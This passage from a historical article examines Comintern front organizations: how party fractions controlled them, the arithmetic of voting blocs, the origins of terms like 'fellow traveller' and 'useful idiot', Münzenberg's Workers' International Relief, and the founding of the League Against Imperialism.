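# Communist front organizations, fellow travellers and the Popular Front

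## What a communist front was and how it was controlled

A communist front was an organization that had its own stated cause and mostly non-communist members, but whose policy communists directed without openly saying so. From 1921 until the Second World War, and again during the Cold War, communists founded or took over such organizations in many countries. People joined to support real causes, such as famine relief, peace and freedom for the colonies. Some members knew who ran the organization and did not mind, but others did not know. These unwitting members saw the names of respected non-communist sponsors on the letterhead, while a hidden core of people decided what the organization would do. Most members never learned these people's role or allegiance.

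Communists spoke of "mass organizations" or, more precisely, "sympathizing mass organizations". The word "front" was used mostly by outsiders, often opponents. Historians use it too, but they define it differently. The British historian E. H. Carr (1976), in *Foundations of a Planned Economy*, gave one chapter to "auxiliary bodies", among them the youth, peasant and relief organizations, and another to "front organizations", where he put the League Against Imperialism and the Friends of the Soviet Union. John Riddell (2021), in *Comintern Outreach*, prefers to place the organizations on a spectrum. At one end was the communist women's movement, which was a wing of the Moscow executive. The red trade union international was formally independent but closely tied to Moscow. Workers' International Relief (WIR), which Lenin had charged the German communist Willi Münzenberg with organizing in 1921,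 according to *Willi Munzenberg propagandist for and against the Comintern*, ran its own affairs from Berlin. The word "front" fits a body less well the more openly Moscow controlled it, because there was less to conceal.

### The Comintern and its parties

The Communist International, or Comintern, began in Moscow in 1919 as a world party of revolution, with the national communist parties as its sections. An Executive Committee, the ECCI, ran it between congresses. Grigory Zinoviev, an old associate of Lenin, chaired the ECCI until he broke with Stalin in 1926. Late that year, Nikolai Bukharin gave his first address to the ECCI as its leading figure, *The International Situation and the Tasks of the Comintern* (1926).

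Formally, the Russian party was one section among many. But in August 1923 its Politburo decided that the time had come for revolution in Germany, and it named a committee of four to supervise policy there. Karl Radek, a member of the committee, later refused an instruction from the Russian Central Committee, saying that he held his post from the ECCI. He was told that he was formally right, but that "it is obvious that we must represent our party in the ECCI". Parties in Berlin or London therefore received the line, as communists called the policy in force at a given time, from outside.

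The German attempt also shows why communists wanted influence beyond their own ranks. The October 1923 plan was based on having half a million rifles, but the party had 11,000. Before acting, its leaders consulted a conference of factory committees at Chemnitz. The Social Democrats there would not endorse the plan, the conference rejected it, and the communists called off the rising. News of the cancellation reached Hamburg too late to prevent two days of small-scale fighting there, in which no organized body of workers joined the communists.

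Representatives of the British party met the ECCI in 1924 to discuss why communism was growing so little in Britain. The meeting led to the creation of the Minority Movement, an organization of left-wing trade unionists. Its second conference, in January 1925, drew 630 delegates who claimed to represent 750,000 union members. A year later the ECCI praised the British party for its influence but complained in the same resolution that it had not turned that influence into membership. The party could still hope to influence many people who would never join it.

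Both the aim and the method had precedents. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin argued that an illegal party needed other organizations around it, with a wide membership and "as loose and as public as possible". Many socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, had affiliated organizations before 1914, and Riddell points out that the Comintern's youth and women's organizations began under the older, socialist International.

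### Front organizations, the united front and the Popular Front

The terms "front organization", "united front" and "Popular Front" refer to different things. A front organization is a body that people can join, with a name, an office and membership dues. The united front was a tactic of joint action with other workers' organizations, above all the Social Democrats. Communists sought this either from the leaders of those organizations or directly from the members, bypassing the leaders. The Popular Front was an open alliance of communists, socialists and liberals against fascism, which the Comintern adopted as its policy in 1935.

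The most important difference here is whether people knew they were dealing with communists. A Social Democrat who negotiated a joint strike with the communists knew, and so did a French liberal who entered an electoral pact with them in 1936, but a member of a front might never deal with the party as such.

An open alliance could still have a hidden purpose. In an early appeal quoted in Links' *The Communist movement at a crossroads*, the Comintern presented the united front directly to workers, reasoning that unity in the workplace would make the parties find joint defence necessary. In October 1923 German communists went as far as joining Social Democrats in the government of Saxony. When the coalition failed, the ECCI sent the German party a furious letter. Moscow had regarded the coalition "only as a military-strategic manoeuvre", a starting point for an armed rising, but the Germans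 had treated it as an ordinary parliamentary partnership. The Social Democratic ministers knew exactly who their partners were but had less chance of knowing what Moscow wanted the partnership for.

Front organizations had to follow the Comintern's policy each time it changed. The united front dated from the early 1920s, after hope of a quick revolution in Europe had faded. From 1928 to about 1934, which communists called the Third Period, the Comintern treated social democrats as the main enemy. It then adopted the Popular Front. It reversed course after the German–Soviet pact of August 1939, and again after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. By then much of the original network had gone. Riddell dates the closure of the large international auxiliaries to between 1935 and the end of 1939, when Stalin's purges were also killing many of the people who had built the Comintern. Only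 the Youth International survived, and it ended with the Comintern in 1943.

### The fraction

Communists controlled a non-party body through the fraction, the Comintern's name for the party members inside it. In its instructions on fractions of 4 February 1924, the Comintern required communists to form one wherever at least three of them belonged to the same organization. The rule covered trade unions, cooperatives, educational societies, sports clubs, committees of the unemployed, town councils and parliaments.

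Suppose a cooperative society in a provincial town had a fraction of communist members, which answered to the party's town committee. Before the society met, the fraction or its bureau discussed every question the society was due to consider, and someone from the party committee had to attend if a question was politically important. Members could argue until the fraction reached a decision. They then all had to speak and vote for it at the society's meeting, whatever their own views, or face party discipline. If the society was about to elect its governing committee, the fraction could nominate candidates only with the party's agreement. The party committee could also add or recall members of the fraction, but it had to give its reasons. After the meeting, the fraction reported to the party committee and received the line for its next work.

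The fraction ran its daily business without interference. If it disagreed fundamentally with the party committee, the two had to reconsider the matter together, but the resulting decision bound the fraction. The Comintern warned in its instructions that the more important a fraction's position, the stronger its tendency to independence might become, so the Central Committee was to choose parliamentary candidates with special care. In March 1926 the ECCI endorsed stricter rules for trade union fractions, which allowed a party committee to annul a fraction's decisions and dismiss its leaders.

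These rules did not require communists to hide their membership. A communist group in a parliament was public anyway. The trade union rules were written on the assumption that workers would hold the whole party responsible for every remark by a fraction member, which makes sense only if the workers knew who the communists were. The rules also required communists to stay within the union's constitution. A fraction by itself is much like a parliamentary party that meets before a debate and then votes together. It becomes the core of a front when the other members do not know that it exists or that its position comes from outside the organization.

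The ECCI came close to writing this down in a resolution of 8 March 1926 on how to consolidate communist influence over the masses. In unions and factories, communists were to build a broad left-wing movement "inseparably bound to the more or less invisible communist fraction". The resolution also described sympathizing mass organizations, such as peace leagues, associations against the oppression of Eastern peoples and societies of friends of the new Russia, as a particularly important form of influence. Their form should be flexible, and they might enrol whole organizations as well as individuals. In every campaign, communists were to bring the most active non-communists into committees, so that something would remain when the campaign was over. The party was to keep the political guidance of all this work, and its members were never to "lose themselves in the masses".

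Otto Kuusinen, a Finnish communist and senior Comintern figure, presented the subject to the same meeting. He argued that without lasting organizations the party faced a labour of Sisyphus, winning influence in one campaign and losing it before the next. He wanted "a whole solar system of organisations and smaller committees around the Communist Party". The smaller bodies were to work under the party's influence but "not under mechanical leadership". This qualification had a practical purpose, though it can also be read as a cover for party control. The British communist George Hardy explained at the meeting that party members who won office in a union needed some freedom, because they would lose their influence if they only recited the communist programme. The Comintern wanted both tight control and wide appeal, although each made the other harder to achieve.

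The Comintern took the matter seriously, but practice did not fully match what was set out on paper. *The Communist International between the 5th and 6th World Congresses* (1928), the Comintern's own report, published by the CPGB, lists organizing communists into groups, or "fractions", within trade unions and other bodies among the main tasks of the organization department. But in 1926 the Comintern's organizational bureau had only eleven responsible workers and five instructors for all the parties of the world, and the department admitted that the state of the fractions was not altogether satisfactory.

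The Comintern gained control of the women's movement but failed to extend its reach. Carr found that by 1926 nobody in the foreign parties still contested the authority of the ECCI's women's secretariat. Kuusinen conceded that year that the parties had carried out its many good resolutions only weakly. In 1928 a German delegate complained that meetings meant to attract women from outside the party had an exclusively communist character. Carr concluded that movements abroad gained nothing from the attempt to impose a uniform directive from Moscow. Instructions could produce a disciplined core, but gathering a membership around it required a cause that outsiders cared about and somebody with the skill to present it.

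### What a disciplined bloc can do in a vote

Where such a membership did exist, simple arithmetic shows how few communists it took to steer it. Suppose a meeting of 100 people has to choose between two motions. Fifteen have agreed beforehand to vote the same way. The other 85 decide independently, and each is equally likely to choose either motion.

The bloc's motion needs 51 votes. It already has 15, so it needs at least 36 of the other 85. If each of those is equally likely to go either way, the motion will get 42.5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 votes (half the square root of 85). It fails to win a majority only if the count falls about one and a half standard deviations or more below that average. The exact probability that it passes is the sum of the binomial terms C(85, k) for k from 36 to 85, divided by 2 to the power of 85, which is about 94%. There is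 roughly a 2% chance of a tie at 50 votes each and a 4% chance of defeat.

| Size of the bloc in a meeting of 100 | Chance that its side reaches 51 votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 15 | 94% |
| 20 | 98% |

A bloc's power comes from independent votes cancelling out. Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, used the same assumption to define a single voter's power as the probability that their vote is decisive when everybody else votes at random. According to *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008), this power shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, much more slowly than the voter's share of the total. In an assembly of 10,000, a bloc of only about 150 people voting together, or 1.5% of those present, wins about 93% of the time.

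Real meetings differ from this one in ways that can help or hurt the bloc. Attendance usually helps it, because its members have orders to turn up. If all 15 come and only 45 of the others do, the chance of a majority rises to 98%. The bloc's members also speak before the vote, and people with no firm view tend to go along with what looks like the general opinion.

The other members' opinions on the question matter more. If each of the other 85 has a 60% chance of voting against the bloc, its success rate falls from 94% to about 37%. A bloc is strong when the other members are divided or indifferent, as they might be over the wording of a resolution or the choice of a secretary, and weak when they already agree. Organized opponents can cancel its advantage. If 15 people are pledged to the other motion and 70 are undecided, each side has a 45% chance of a majority, and otherwise the vote is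 tied.

The British Communist Party had 15 members among the 1,100 delegates at the Labour Party conference in Liverpool in October 1925. The same calculation would give them a 66% chance of carrying an evenly balanced question. But they never got to vote on the question they cared about, whether the Labour Party should admit their party as an affiliate. The chair ruled it out of order because the conference had voted on it the year before and, under its rules, could not return to it for three years.

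Liverpool shows how much depends on who chairs the meetings and draws up the agenda. In a body they had founded, communists could do both from the start. According to Carr, the Comintern's emissaries attended the 1927 Brussels congress that founded the League Against Imperialism, but they were not delegates and took no part in the proceedings. An efficient secretariat drafted resolutions, and the delegates passed them unanimously. The party's rules for candidates therefore probably mattered more in a front than its rules for voting, because a sympathetic secretary could influence the organization every week, while a voting bloc could do so only when the members met.

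### Where the names came from

Popular accounts credit famous communists with coining three lasting expressions for the people around the communist parties, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

"Fellow traveller" translates the Russian *poputchik*, one who goes the same way. Reference works usually say that Anatoly Lunacharsky, the first Soviet commissar for education, coined the term and that Leon Trotsky popularized it in *Literature and Revolution* (1923). Trotsky used it for Russian writers who accepted the revolution without being revolutionaries, and he asked how far such a person would go. He remarked that "the old Socialists" had used the word in this sense, so it probably predates both men's use of it.

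Fred Shapiro (2022), in *Antedating of "Fellow Traveler"*, traced the English term to the 1925 translation of Trotsky's book, two years before the Oxford English Dictionary's first example. Garson O'Toole (2022), in *Antedating of "Fellow Traveler"*, discussed an earlier case that another researcher had found in a 1912 socialist tract by Jacob Rubin, but there the term refers to policies that resemble socialism, not to people. The meaning most readers now know, a person who supports communist causes or the Soviet Union without joining the party, was in American use by 1936, when the columnist Max Lerner used the term in the title of an article on Roosevelt. Robert Stripling, later the chief investigator of the House Un-American Activities Committee, wrongly credited the term to the ex-sympathizer J. B. Matthews, whose *Odyssey of a Fellow Traveler* appeared in 1938, when the term was already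 in use.

Münzenberg is said to have privately called the organizations he created "Innocents' clubs." The phrase fits his reputation, but the attribution is unproven because the accounts that repeat it generally rely on other people's descriptions of him and do not cite a speech, letter or article in which he used the words.

A similar phrase from Yugoslavia is better documented. Word Histories' *'useful idiot'* (2021) found "useful innocents" in an American newspaper of September 1946, as a translation of the Serbo-Croat *koristne budale*, which more literally means "useful fools". The next month Bogdan Raditsa, who had escaped from Yugoslavia, explained in *The Reader's Digest* that communists there used the phrase for sincere democrats who agreed to work with them, and he included himself.

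Nobody has found "useful idiots", the phrase most often credited to Lenin, in his works. In 1987 the journalist William Safire asked the Library of Congress to look for it, but a senior librarian could not find it. The two words appeared together in a London weekly in 1864, but they described a foolish French voter and had nothing to do with communism. *Useful Idiots, Koristne Budale, Useful Innocents, Useful Fools* (O'Toole, 2019) gives 6 April 1948 as the date of the first exact match in English for the modern sense. A newspaper report of that date, reprinted by Word Histories, describes an attack by Italy's interior minister, Mario Scelba, on the socialist leader Pietro Nenni.

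Lenin had been dead for 24 years by then, and the phrase was attributed to him only later. The earliest attribution that Shapiro (2014), in *USEFUL IDIOTS*, could find in newspapers dates from July 1961. He also found what seems to be a 1951 book on Italy by Giovanni Engely containing the words "as Lenin called them". O'Toole (2014), in *USEFUL IDIOTS*, thought this match very promising but still in need of checking. Stripling and the US attorney general Francis Biddle also credited Lenin with Kuusinen's solar system metaphor.

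Nenni, the first target of "useful idiot" in its modern sense, led his own party and had openly allied it with the communists. Scelba criticized him for misjudging what they would do with the alliance, not for failing to know who they were.

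## Famine relief: Workers' International Relief, 1921–1935

In the summer of 1921 people began to starve along the Volga, after a drought and seven years of war, revolution and grain requisitioning. About five million died, according to the International Institute of Social History's *Workers International Relief*. The Soviet government could not feed the starving and grudgingly accepted help from the American Relief Administration (ARA), which Herbert Hoover directed. The Bolsheviks lost considerable prestige by taking food from capitalist powers, as Kasper Braskén points out in *Mot hunger, krig och fascism!* (2009), and they suspected that the aid had a political purpose. Lenin also saw a chance to rally foreign workers behind Soviet Russia, and he put Willi Münzenberg in charge of organizing their help.

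### Münzenberg and his headquarters

Münzenberg, then 31, came from Erfurt in central Germany. He had worked in a shoe factory before moving in 1909 to Switzerland, where he became a leader of the socialist youth movement. In 1916 he and Lenin often met at each other's homes in Zurich. When Lenin left for Russia by train in April 1917, Münzenberg stayed behind, probably because he risked arrest or conscription if he crossed Germany. The Swiss expelled him in November 1918. He joined the new German Communist Party (KPD), spent five months in prison after the failed rising of January 1919, and then led the Communist Youth International from Berlin until the summer of 1921.

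He lost that post after personal and political conflicts with Zinoviev, and the famine work took its place. Riddell, in *‘International Workers Aid’ 1921–37*, traces the commission to a letter from Zinoviev himself, while Braskén credits Lenin. Either way, the commission came from the movement's leaders in Moscow, not from the KPD, which helps to explain Münzenberg's unusual position in Germany. He sat in the Reichstag as a communist from 1924 to 1933, but he had his own staff and newspapers, and his friendship with Lenin gave him some protection from the KPD's leaders. They questioned WIR's activities throughout its existence, and the party and WIR never worked well together.

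Münzenberg also had some independence from Moscow. Carr, quoted by Riddell, observed that WIR was almost the only Comintern auxiliary with headquarters abroad, and that it escaped daily supervision by Comintern officials. A 2005 review in The New York Review of Books notes that after 1923 Münzenberg often started campaigns that the Comintern approved only afterwards. When Bukharin asked him in 1926 what support he needed for a new anti-colonial league, he answered, "Only that no one gets in our way." However, he kept to the party line in his speeches and publications.

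### The appeal and the collections

On 12 August 1921 Münzenberg's committee issued its first appeal for workers to help the starving in Russia, a cause few people could object to. The Comintern first tried to run the campaign as a united front, but its representatives met the socialist and trade union internationals twice in Berlin without result. In Czechoslovakia a joint committee formed, but it broke up after a few months over who should control the money. Münzenberg (1922), in *Report on Workers’ Relief*, described these failures to the Comintern's Fourth Congress and explained how the communists had continued with their own committees.

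The committees looked for well-known sponsors. That autumn Albert Einstein, the French writers Henri Barbusse and Anatole France, the artist Käthe Kollwitz and the mayor of Stockholm lent their names, alongside open communists such as Clara Zetkin. In Braskén's account, these names drew public interest and made the campaign's claim to be independent more credible. Münzenberg usually stayed out of public view because he understood that a planned campaign often did better if it looked spontaneous.

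Describing the collections, Münzenberg told the congress about women in England and Holland who gave up their wedding rings, and about children who sold their pencils. In Switzerland, he said, 250,000 trade unionists and social democrats had raised 80,000 francs in a campaign of their own, while the relief committee of a communist party with a few thousand members had raised 540,000. He had a reason to choose flattering comparisons, because he was trying to persuade delegates who doubted that the relief work should continue. But if the Swiss figures are even roughly right, most of the committee's money must have come from people outside the party.

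He told the delegates that the campaign's "primary importance is political not charitable", and complained that some German communists had treated it as mere philanthropy. In America, it had allowed communists to reach trade unionists for the first time and unite them in relief work under party control. In Japan, trade unions and even a middle-class women's league had joined associations "controlled secretly by the Communist Party". Presumably most of the women in that league did not know about the party's control. The Comintern nevertheless printed the speech in its press bulletin before the end of the month, where any opponent could read it.

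### The Friends of Soviet Russia

The American committee, the Friends of Soviet Russia (FSR), had more than 200 local branches. It is unusually well documented because its critics pushed it into opening its books. In July and August 1922 the *Jewish Daily Forward*, a socialist newspaper in New York, accused it of extravagance and of spending famine money on communist propaganda. The FSR asked five outsiders to investigate, chaired by Roger Baldwin, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. None of them belonged to the Workers' Party, the communists' legal party in the United States. The *Forward*'s editor, Abraham Cahan, still refused to deal with them, objecting that the accused organization had appointed them.

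*Report of the Investigating Committee of Five* (Baldwin, Thomas and colleagues, 1922) was based on a certified audit that an independent accountant checked. The FSR had raised about $750,000. It had spent between 20 and 25 cents of every dollar on raising the money and shipping the food, which the committee did not consider high compared with other Russian relief organizations. The FSR had spent nearly $17,000 on newspaper advertisements, less than $5,000 of it in communist papers. A suspicious jump in expenses in May 1922 was largely due to a $7,500 fee to one man for a confidential trip to Russia.

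The committee found no evidence that anyone had diverted famine money to politics. It did find that most of the FSR's 41 organizers were members or known sympathizers of the Workers' Party, and that they did party work in their "free time" while travelling for famine relief. Baldwin and colleagues recommended that the FSR forbid this. They did not think the FSR had deceived its donors, since its letterhead showed that party members controlled it. This information was available to donors in New York, though apparently not to the Japanese women's league, and nobody knows how many donors looked at it.

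The investigators did not examine the accounts of the local branches, where they thought some money might have gone missing, or check whether the food reached the people it was meant for. The FSR had declined to take part when other American relief organizations sent a committee to inspect the work in Russia.

### How much reached the famine area

Most of the figures for the worldwide campaign come from Münzenberg himself. He put the communist committees' total at over $2.5 million and said they had used it to send about 30,000 tons of food and other supplies to Russia. He also said they had fully supported 200,000 to 220,000 people during the famine months, but admitted that some of his colleagues in the famine area had kept no exact statistics. WIR had also handed its distribution network over to the Soviet government, and it gave out food in the name of the Communist International.

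Even on these figures, WIR was a small part of the foreign effort. Münzenberg told the congress that all foreign organizations together, including the ARA, had sent 33 million poods of grain by August 1922. That is about 540,000 tonnes (a pood is about 16.4 kilograms), so WIR's 30,000 tons would be between 5 and 6% of the total. The gap in people fed was wider. Historians usually credit the ARA with feeding more than ten million people a day at its peak in August 1922, about fifty times as many as WIR. *The Red Millionaire* (2003), a biography of Münzenberg by the American historian Sean McMeekin, calls WIR's money "the merest trickle" of the world's famine relief, and Münzenberg's own numbers largely support that description.

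Münzenberg also gave a larger figure, saying that "the proletariat" had "directly or indirectly" collected $5 million. He compared this with the savings that the Soviet state had set aside for heavy industry, which were twice as large. He did not explain how he reached the $5 million, which included money from socialist trade unions that had refused to work with him. Riddell goes slightly further than Münzenberg did, repeating the comparison as though WIR alone had contributed half as much as the state invested in heavy industry.

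| Figure | Who gave it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| $750,000 raised by the FSR | Baldwin and colleagues | Audited accounts of the national office |
| $2.5 million raised by all communist committees, 1921–22 | Münzenberg | His statement to the Comintern |
| 200,000–220,000 people fed | Münzenberg | His statement, with incomplete records |
| £2 million raised in five years | Münzenberg (1926), in *Five Years of Workers International Relief* | His anniversary article, partly an estimate |
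| 15 million members in 1926 | Münzenberg | Mostly unions that joined as a body |
| 105,000 German members in 1931 | WIR | Its own count; Braskén thinks the true number was below 100,000 |

WIR's total of 15 million members included 8 million Russian trade unionists, whose unions had affiliated collectively, and 600,000 trade unionists in Japan. In Germany, where WIR was strongest, it probably never had many more than 100,000 individual members.

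### From relief to films and newspapers

By the end of 1922 the emergency was passing and donors were tired. In October Münzenberg (1922) had assured readers that the money reaching Berlin had increased considerably, but in December he told the congress that the collections could not continue in their existing form. He wanted to replace them with "economic help" for Soviet reconstruction. WIR already ran a fishery at Astrakhan and three farms near Kazan, which fed just over a hundred children. It was also raising a loan of a million dollars, to which the Deutsche Bank had subscribed. Münzenberg said the material side of the loan was secondary and its main purpose was to use films and newspapers to reach people who ignored ordinary communist propaganda.

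The reconstruction programme seems to have failed as a business. McMeekin describes it as a pyramid scheme that collapsed through fraud, mismanagement and debt, and says Münzenberg took money from the FSR committees to keep it going. The Baldwin committee had found no diversion of money in New York, but it did not check what Berlin did with the money, so its finding does not contradict McMeekin. In *Comintern Con-Man*, a review of McMeekin's book, Grutchfield (2005) says the Soviet ventures lost large amounts that donors had ostensibly given for the famine.

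WIR took up a new cause in the German crisis of 1923. As inflation destroyed wages, WIR opened kitchens in the larger industrial towns and gave free hot meals and bread to workers, the unemployed and children. That December, some people in the Comintern still wanted to close WIR, as did International Red Aid, a rival communist relief organization. Osip Piatnitsky, one of the most powerful officials in the Comintern, defended it. In January 1924 the German authorities banned WIR's collections in parts of the country because they judged its aims mainly political. WIR then fed strikers' families and, in 1925, campaigned for Chinese workers. That campaign led to its part in preparing the 1927 anti-colonial congress in Brussels.

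At a meeting in Moscow in December 1925, Münzenberg and WIR's executive decided to expand the organization worldwide. According to Braskén, they planned to use it to spread communist propaganda in countries where communism was not yet established. Berlin remained the centre, and Münzenberg built a group of companies there so closely entangled with WIR that it is hard to separate the charity from the businesses. The companies included a publishing house, a book club, film distribution and several newspapers.

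The best known of these papers was the *Arbeiter-Illustrierte-Zeitung* (AIZ), or Workers' Illustrated Newspaper, a photographic weekly that ran John Heartfield's photomontages. By 1928 it sold 350,000 copies a week, a figure McMeekin accepts even though he accuses Münzenberg of inflating circulations. Braskén gives 400,000 to 500,000 for its peak in the early 1930s. Either figure is several times WIR's German membership. The evening paper *Welt am Abend* sold 180,000 copies a day, making it Berlin's fourth-largest daily. In 1929 Piatnitsky himself called the official communist press "very boring" beside Münzenberg's papers, which he noted had readers far outside the party.

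None of these ventures seems to have made a profit. McMeekin found that the AIZ lost money, that its Austrian, Swiss and Czechoslovak offshoots lost more, and that the dailies could not attract enough advertisers. Even Sergei Eisenstein's film *Battleship Potemkin*, which WIR brought to Germany, drew large audiences but earned WIR no profit. The Comintern covered the losses. Neither Grutchfield's review of McMeekin's book nor the one in The New York Review of Books gives a total for these subsidies, so their size relative to the workers' donations remains unclear. Grutchfield also points out that McMeekin did not compare the losses with those of ordinary German publishers and film companies in the same turbulent years.

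Judging Münzenberg by his balance sheets overlooks the fact that the Comintern paid him to spread a message. The New York Review of Books observes that spending so much on publicity "was precisely the point", though donors who thought their money was buying bread would have found this a poor defence. Every shipload of aid supplied photographs for the papers, and the publicity brought in new supporters for the next campaign.

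### The dispute between McMeekin and Braskén

McMeekin portrays Münzenberg as a Comintern functionary who took orders from Moscow and wasted its money. McMeekin worked mainly from the Comintern's files in Moscow, which cover almost all of its dealings with Münzenberg from 1918 to 1938. He also used East German and American collections, and found a previously unknown early autobiography in the Swiss police archives. Reviewers have accepted most of what he found in these archives but objected to how he used it. The Nation's *Willi the Red* grants that "the facts are here" but calls the light he casts on them "harsh and distorting". It notes that McMeekin found none of Münzenberg's enemies calling him the "Red Millionaire", and that Münzenberg's partner, Babette Gross, had mentioned the label only to refute it. Grutchfield finds it inconsistent that McMeekin blames Münzenberg for turning German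 workers against the Social Democrats when they should have been fighting Hitler, yet spends much of the book on how few workers Münzenberg reached.

Braskén, in *The International Workers' Relief, Communism, and Transnational Solidarity* (2015), treats WIR as a movement of people who believed in helping workers in other countries. He also used the Moscow files, but combined them with German records, including those of the police and ministries that had watched WIR, so he could check its publicity against the reports of hostile outsiders. He had warned earlier that the German archives alone make WIR's link with the Comintern look faint, whereas the Russian ones show constant contact. Fredrik Petersson, a historian of the League Against Imperialism who travelled to the Moscow archive with Braskén, calls McMeekin's book biased.

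Both sides therefore accept that Moscow stood behind WIR, but they disagree about what follows from it. Braskén rejects the word "front" because he thinks it implies a hidden connection, whereas WIR boasted that Lenin had initiated it, had a communist member of the Reichstag as its general secretary, and openly supported the Soviet Union. In his view, it mostly gave people who already sympathized something to do without joining the party, rather than luring the innocent. Braskén (2013) also argues that historians should judge its influence by the events it organized rather than by its membership lists. Tens of thousands of people came to its solidarity festival in Berlin on a midsummer evening in 1931.

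He is right that Münzenberg's politics were no secret in Weimar Berlin, but WIR was less candid than this suggests. It declared itself above parties. In his 1926 anniversary article, written nine months after the Moscow meeting on spreading communist propaganda through WIR, Münzenberg dismissed as a "fairy-tale" the claim that it was a manoeuvre of the Communist International. The German and Austrian Social Democrats took the claim seriously enough to expel members who joined. A worker could know that communists ran WIR and still not know what they had decided to use it for. In Japan, by Münzenberg's own account, the communists also concealed that they controlled it.

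WIR did provide relief, whatever its scale. In about 1930 the Catholic welfare organization Caritas, which had no reason to flatter communists, reviewed the accusation that WIR was purely a propaganda machine and concluded that it had always given practical help to people in need as well. McMeekin's accounts show that WIR was an expensive way to deliver food, but they are much weaker evidence of how it affected the communists' reputation, a question he largely leaves aside.

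### International Red Aid

The Comintern created International Red Aid in 1922 to support imprisoned and persecuted revolutionaries and their families. Red Aid wanted WIR closed in 1923. It campaigned for Sacco and Vanzetti, the Italian anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927, and for the Scottsboro Boys, nine black teenagers accused of rape in Alabama. At its peak in 1932–33 it claimed over 14 million members in 73 national sections, almost as many as the 15 million WIR claimed. Both figures call for caution, particularly since one person could be counted in both.

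Red Aid's cause was also more openly political. A famine appeal could attract people with no opinion about communism, but those who paid dues to help jailed revolutionaries had at least some idea of the politics they were supporting. Campaigns for defendants who were not communists, such as Sacco and Vanzetti, broadened Red Aid's appeal, bringing it closer to that of the original famine campaign.

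### The end of WIR

WIR became more openly revolutionary. At its tenth-anniversary congress in Berlin in October 1931, Münzenberg said that WIR could not abolish poverty under capitalism and described it as an aid organization for the fighting proletariat. After the Nazis took power in 1933, they banned WIR, and Münzenberg escaped to Paris. Braskén (2021) describes in *‘Aid the victims of German fascism!’* how WIR's foreign contacts helped him build new anti-fascist committees there within weeks. An illegal remnant of WIR kept publishing a small paper in Germany until the summer of 1935.

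Riddell links WIR's dissolution to the Popular Front, arguing that WIR's campaigns against colonialism would have embarrassed the Comintern as it sought allies in the colonial powers. The dates only partly support this. Police arrested WIR's German leaders in June 1935 and reported that the leaders had already been ordered to dissolve the organization and move its remaining staff to other communist bodies. The Comintern congress that adopted the Popular Front did not open until July. The policy was already taking shape before the congress, so it may still have contributed, but the officials who reviewed WIR in Moscow gave a simpler reason, criticizing Münzenberg for failing to rebuild the organization after Hitler came to power.

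Accounts differ over whether the Comintern's secretariat or the Soviet party's Central Committee made the confidential decision to wind up Workers' International Relief (WIR). The Comintern issued its final instructions on 14 September 1935. It left Münzenberg with a seat on the small committee it had selected to close the organization. It also planned to preserve WIR's knowledge of welfare work in a legal institute for social policy in Paris, but Braskén could not establish whether the institute ever opened.

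## Anti-colonialism: the League Against Imperialism, 1927–1937

The League Against Imperialism, founded in Brussels in February 1927, brought together independence movements from the colonies and their supporters in Europe and America. Its executive included Jawaharlal Nehru, later the first prime minister of India, and Mohammad Hatta, later vice-president of Indonesia. Münzenberg and the Comintern had created the League, and historians know in unusual detail how, because Münzenberg worked in Berlin and had to write to Moscow for money and permission, and the Comintern kept the letters. Petersson's *We Are Neither Visionaries Nor Utopian Dreamers* follows the letters through 1925 and 1926, often week by week, alongside what the German and British authorities found out.

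### From Shanghai to Brussels

On 30 May 1925 police in the British concession in Shanghai killed thirteen people at a demonstration. Strikes spread through China, and WIR began a solidarity campaign called "Hands off China". The campaign ended on 16 August with a congress in Berlin, where the police counted 600 people and Münzenberg nearly 1,000. He announced that WIR had collected a million gold marks since June, but four fifths of the money had come from the Soviet Union.

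After the congress some Chinese professors and trade unionists approached Münzenberg, apparently without realizing that he ran WIR. They suggested that WIR hold a much larger congress against colonialism, in Brussels or Copenhagen. Two days later he wrote to Zinoviev that the idea made him happy and that he would try to come to Moscow to discuss it. He assured Zinoviev that WIR could organize such a congress, though it then had few contacts outside the communist movement.

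In December 1925, during a revolt against French rule in Syria, Münzenberg set up a committee against "the cruelties in Syria". He told the Comintern that it should be "totally separate in its organisation" from Workers' International Relief (WIR), and chose Fritz Danziger, a non-communist socialist, to lead it. The committee gathered 44 signatures from writers, artists and doctors, but WIR never managed to deliver relief to Syria. In January 1926 Münzenberg told a colleague in Moscow that he wanted to turn the committee into an independent organization against colonialism, with non-communists in the leading positions, while keeping it "steady in our hands".

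That organization, the League against Colonial Oppression, began on 10 February 1926 at a meeting of 43 people in the Berlin Rathauskeller. Danziger became its chairman. Louis Gibarti, a Hungarian communist whose real name was Laszlo Dobos, was the secretary who handled most of its letters. The organization served for a year as the office that prepared the Brussels congress and was then replaced by the League Against Imperialism.

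### What the Comintern wanted

In March 1926 the ECCI appointed a commission under M. N. Roy, an Indian communist at Comintern headquarters, to examine Münzenberg's plan. The commission thought a congress might succeed in making contact with anti-colonial activists where the Comintern had failed. In confidential instructions of 29 May, the ECCI's secretariat said the new league's purpose was to act as "a neutral intermediary between the Communist International and nationalist movements in the ...". Nationalists who refused to deal with the Comintern might still respond to a league in Berlin with a non-communist chairman.

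Further instructions followed on 2 July. Münzenberg was to form a communist fraction that would direct all the league's work at the congress but "remain as much as possible in the background". The aim was to keep the communists' ties to the league and the congress from being too obvious. This went further than the general rules on fractions, which did not require communists to hide. Some communists would have preferred to be open, including Shapurji Saklatvala, a member of the British parliament, who advised Münzenberg and Gibarti to treat the Russian connection "boldly and without reservations".

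Münzenberg had told Bukharin that he needed only to be left alone, but in his letters of 1926 he repeatedly asked Moscow for a "reliable comrade." In June he threatened to turn the congress into a purely WIR affair if Moscow went on ignoring him. In September he told Bukharin that he was handling only the organization and the technical side, and that someone from the Comintern would have to prepare the politics. He did resent interference from the German party, and objected when Roy's commission asked it to inspect the league.

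He understood why the fraction had to stay hidden. In January 1927 he wrote to Mauno Heimo, a Finnish official at Comintern headquarters, that the liberals, trade unionists and social democrats involved really believed they were leading the congress. "This belief has to be maintained at any cost," he added.

### Money, dates and speakers

Petersson's documents show how the congress budget developed. In September 1926 Münzenberg sent Bukharin an estimate of $15,000, of which WIR would pay $10,000 and the Comintern $5,000. In early January 1927 he demanded that Piatnitsky, who controlled the Comintern's money, put the $5,000 into one of his Berlin bank accounts. Piatnitsky's own budget, dated 15 January, cut the total to $13,625.

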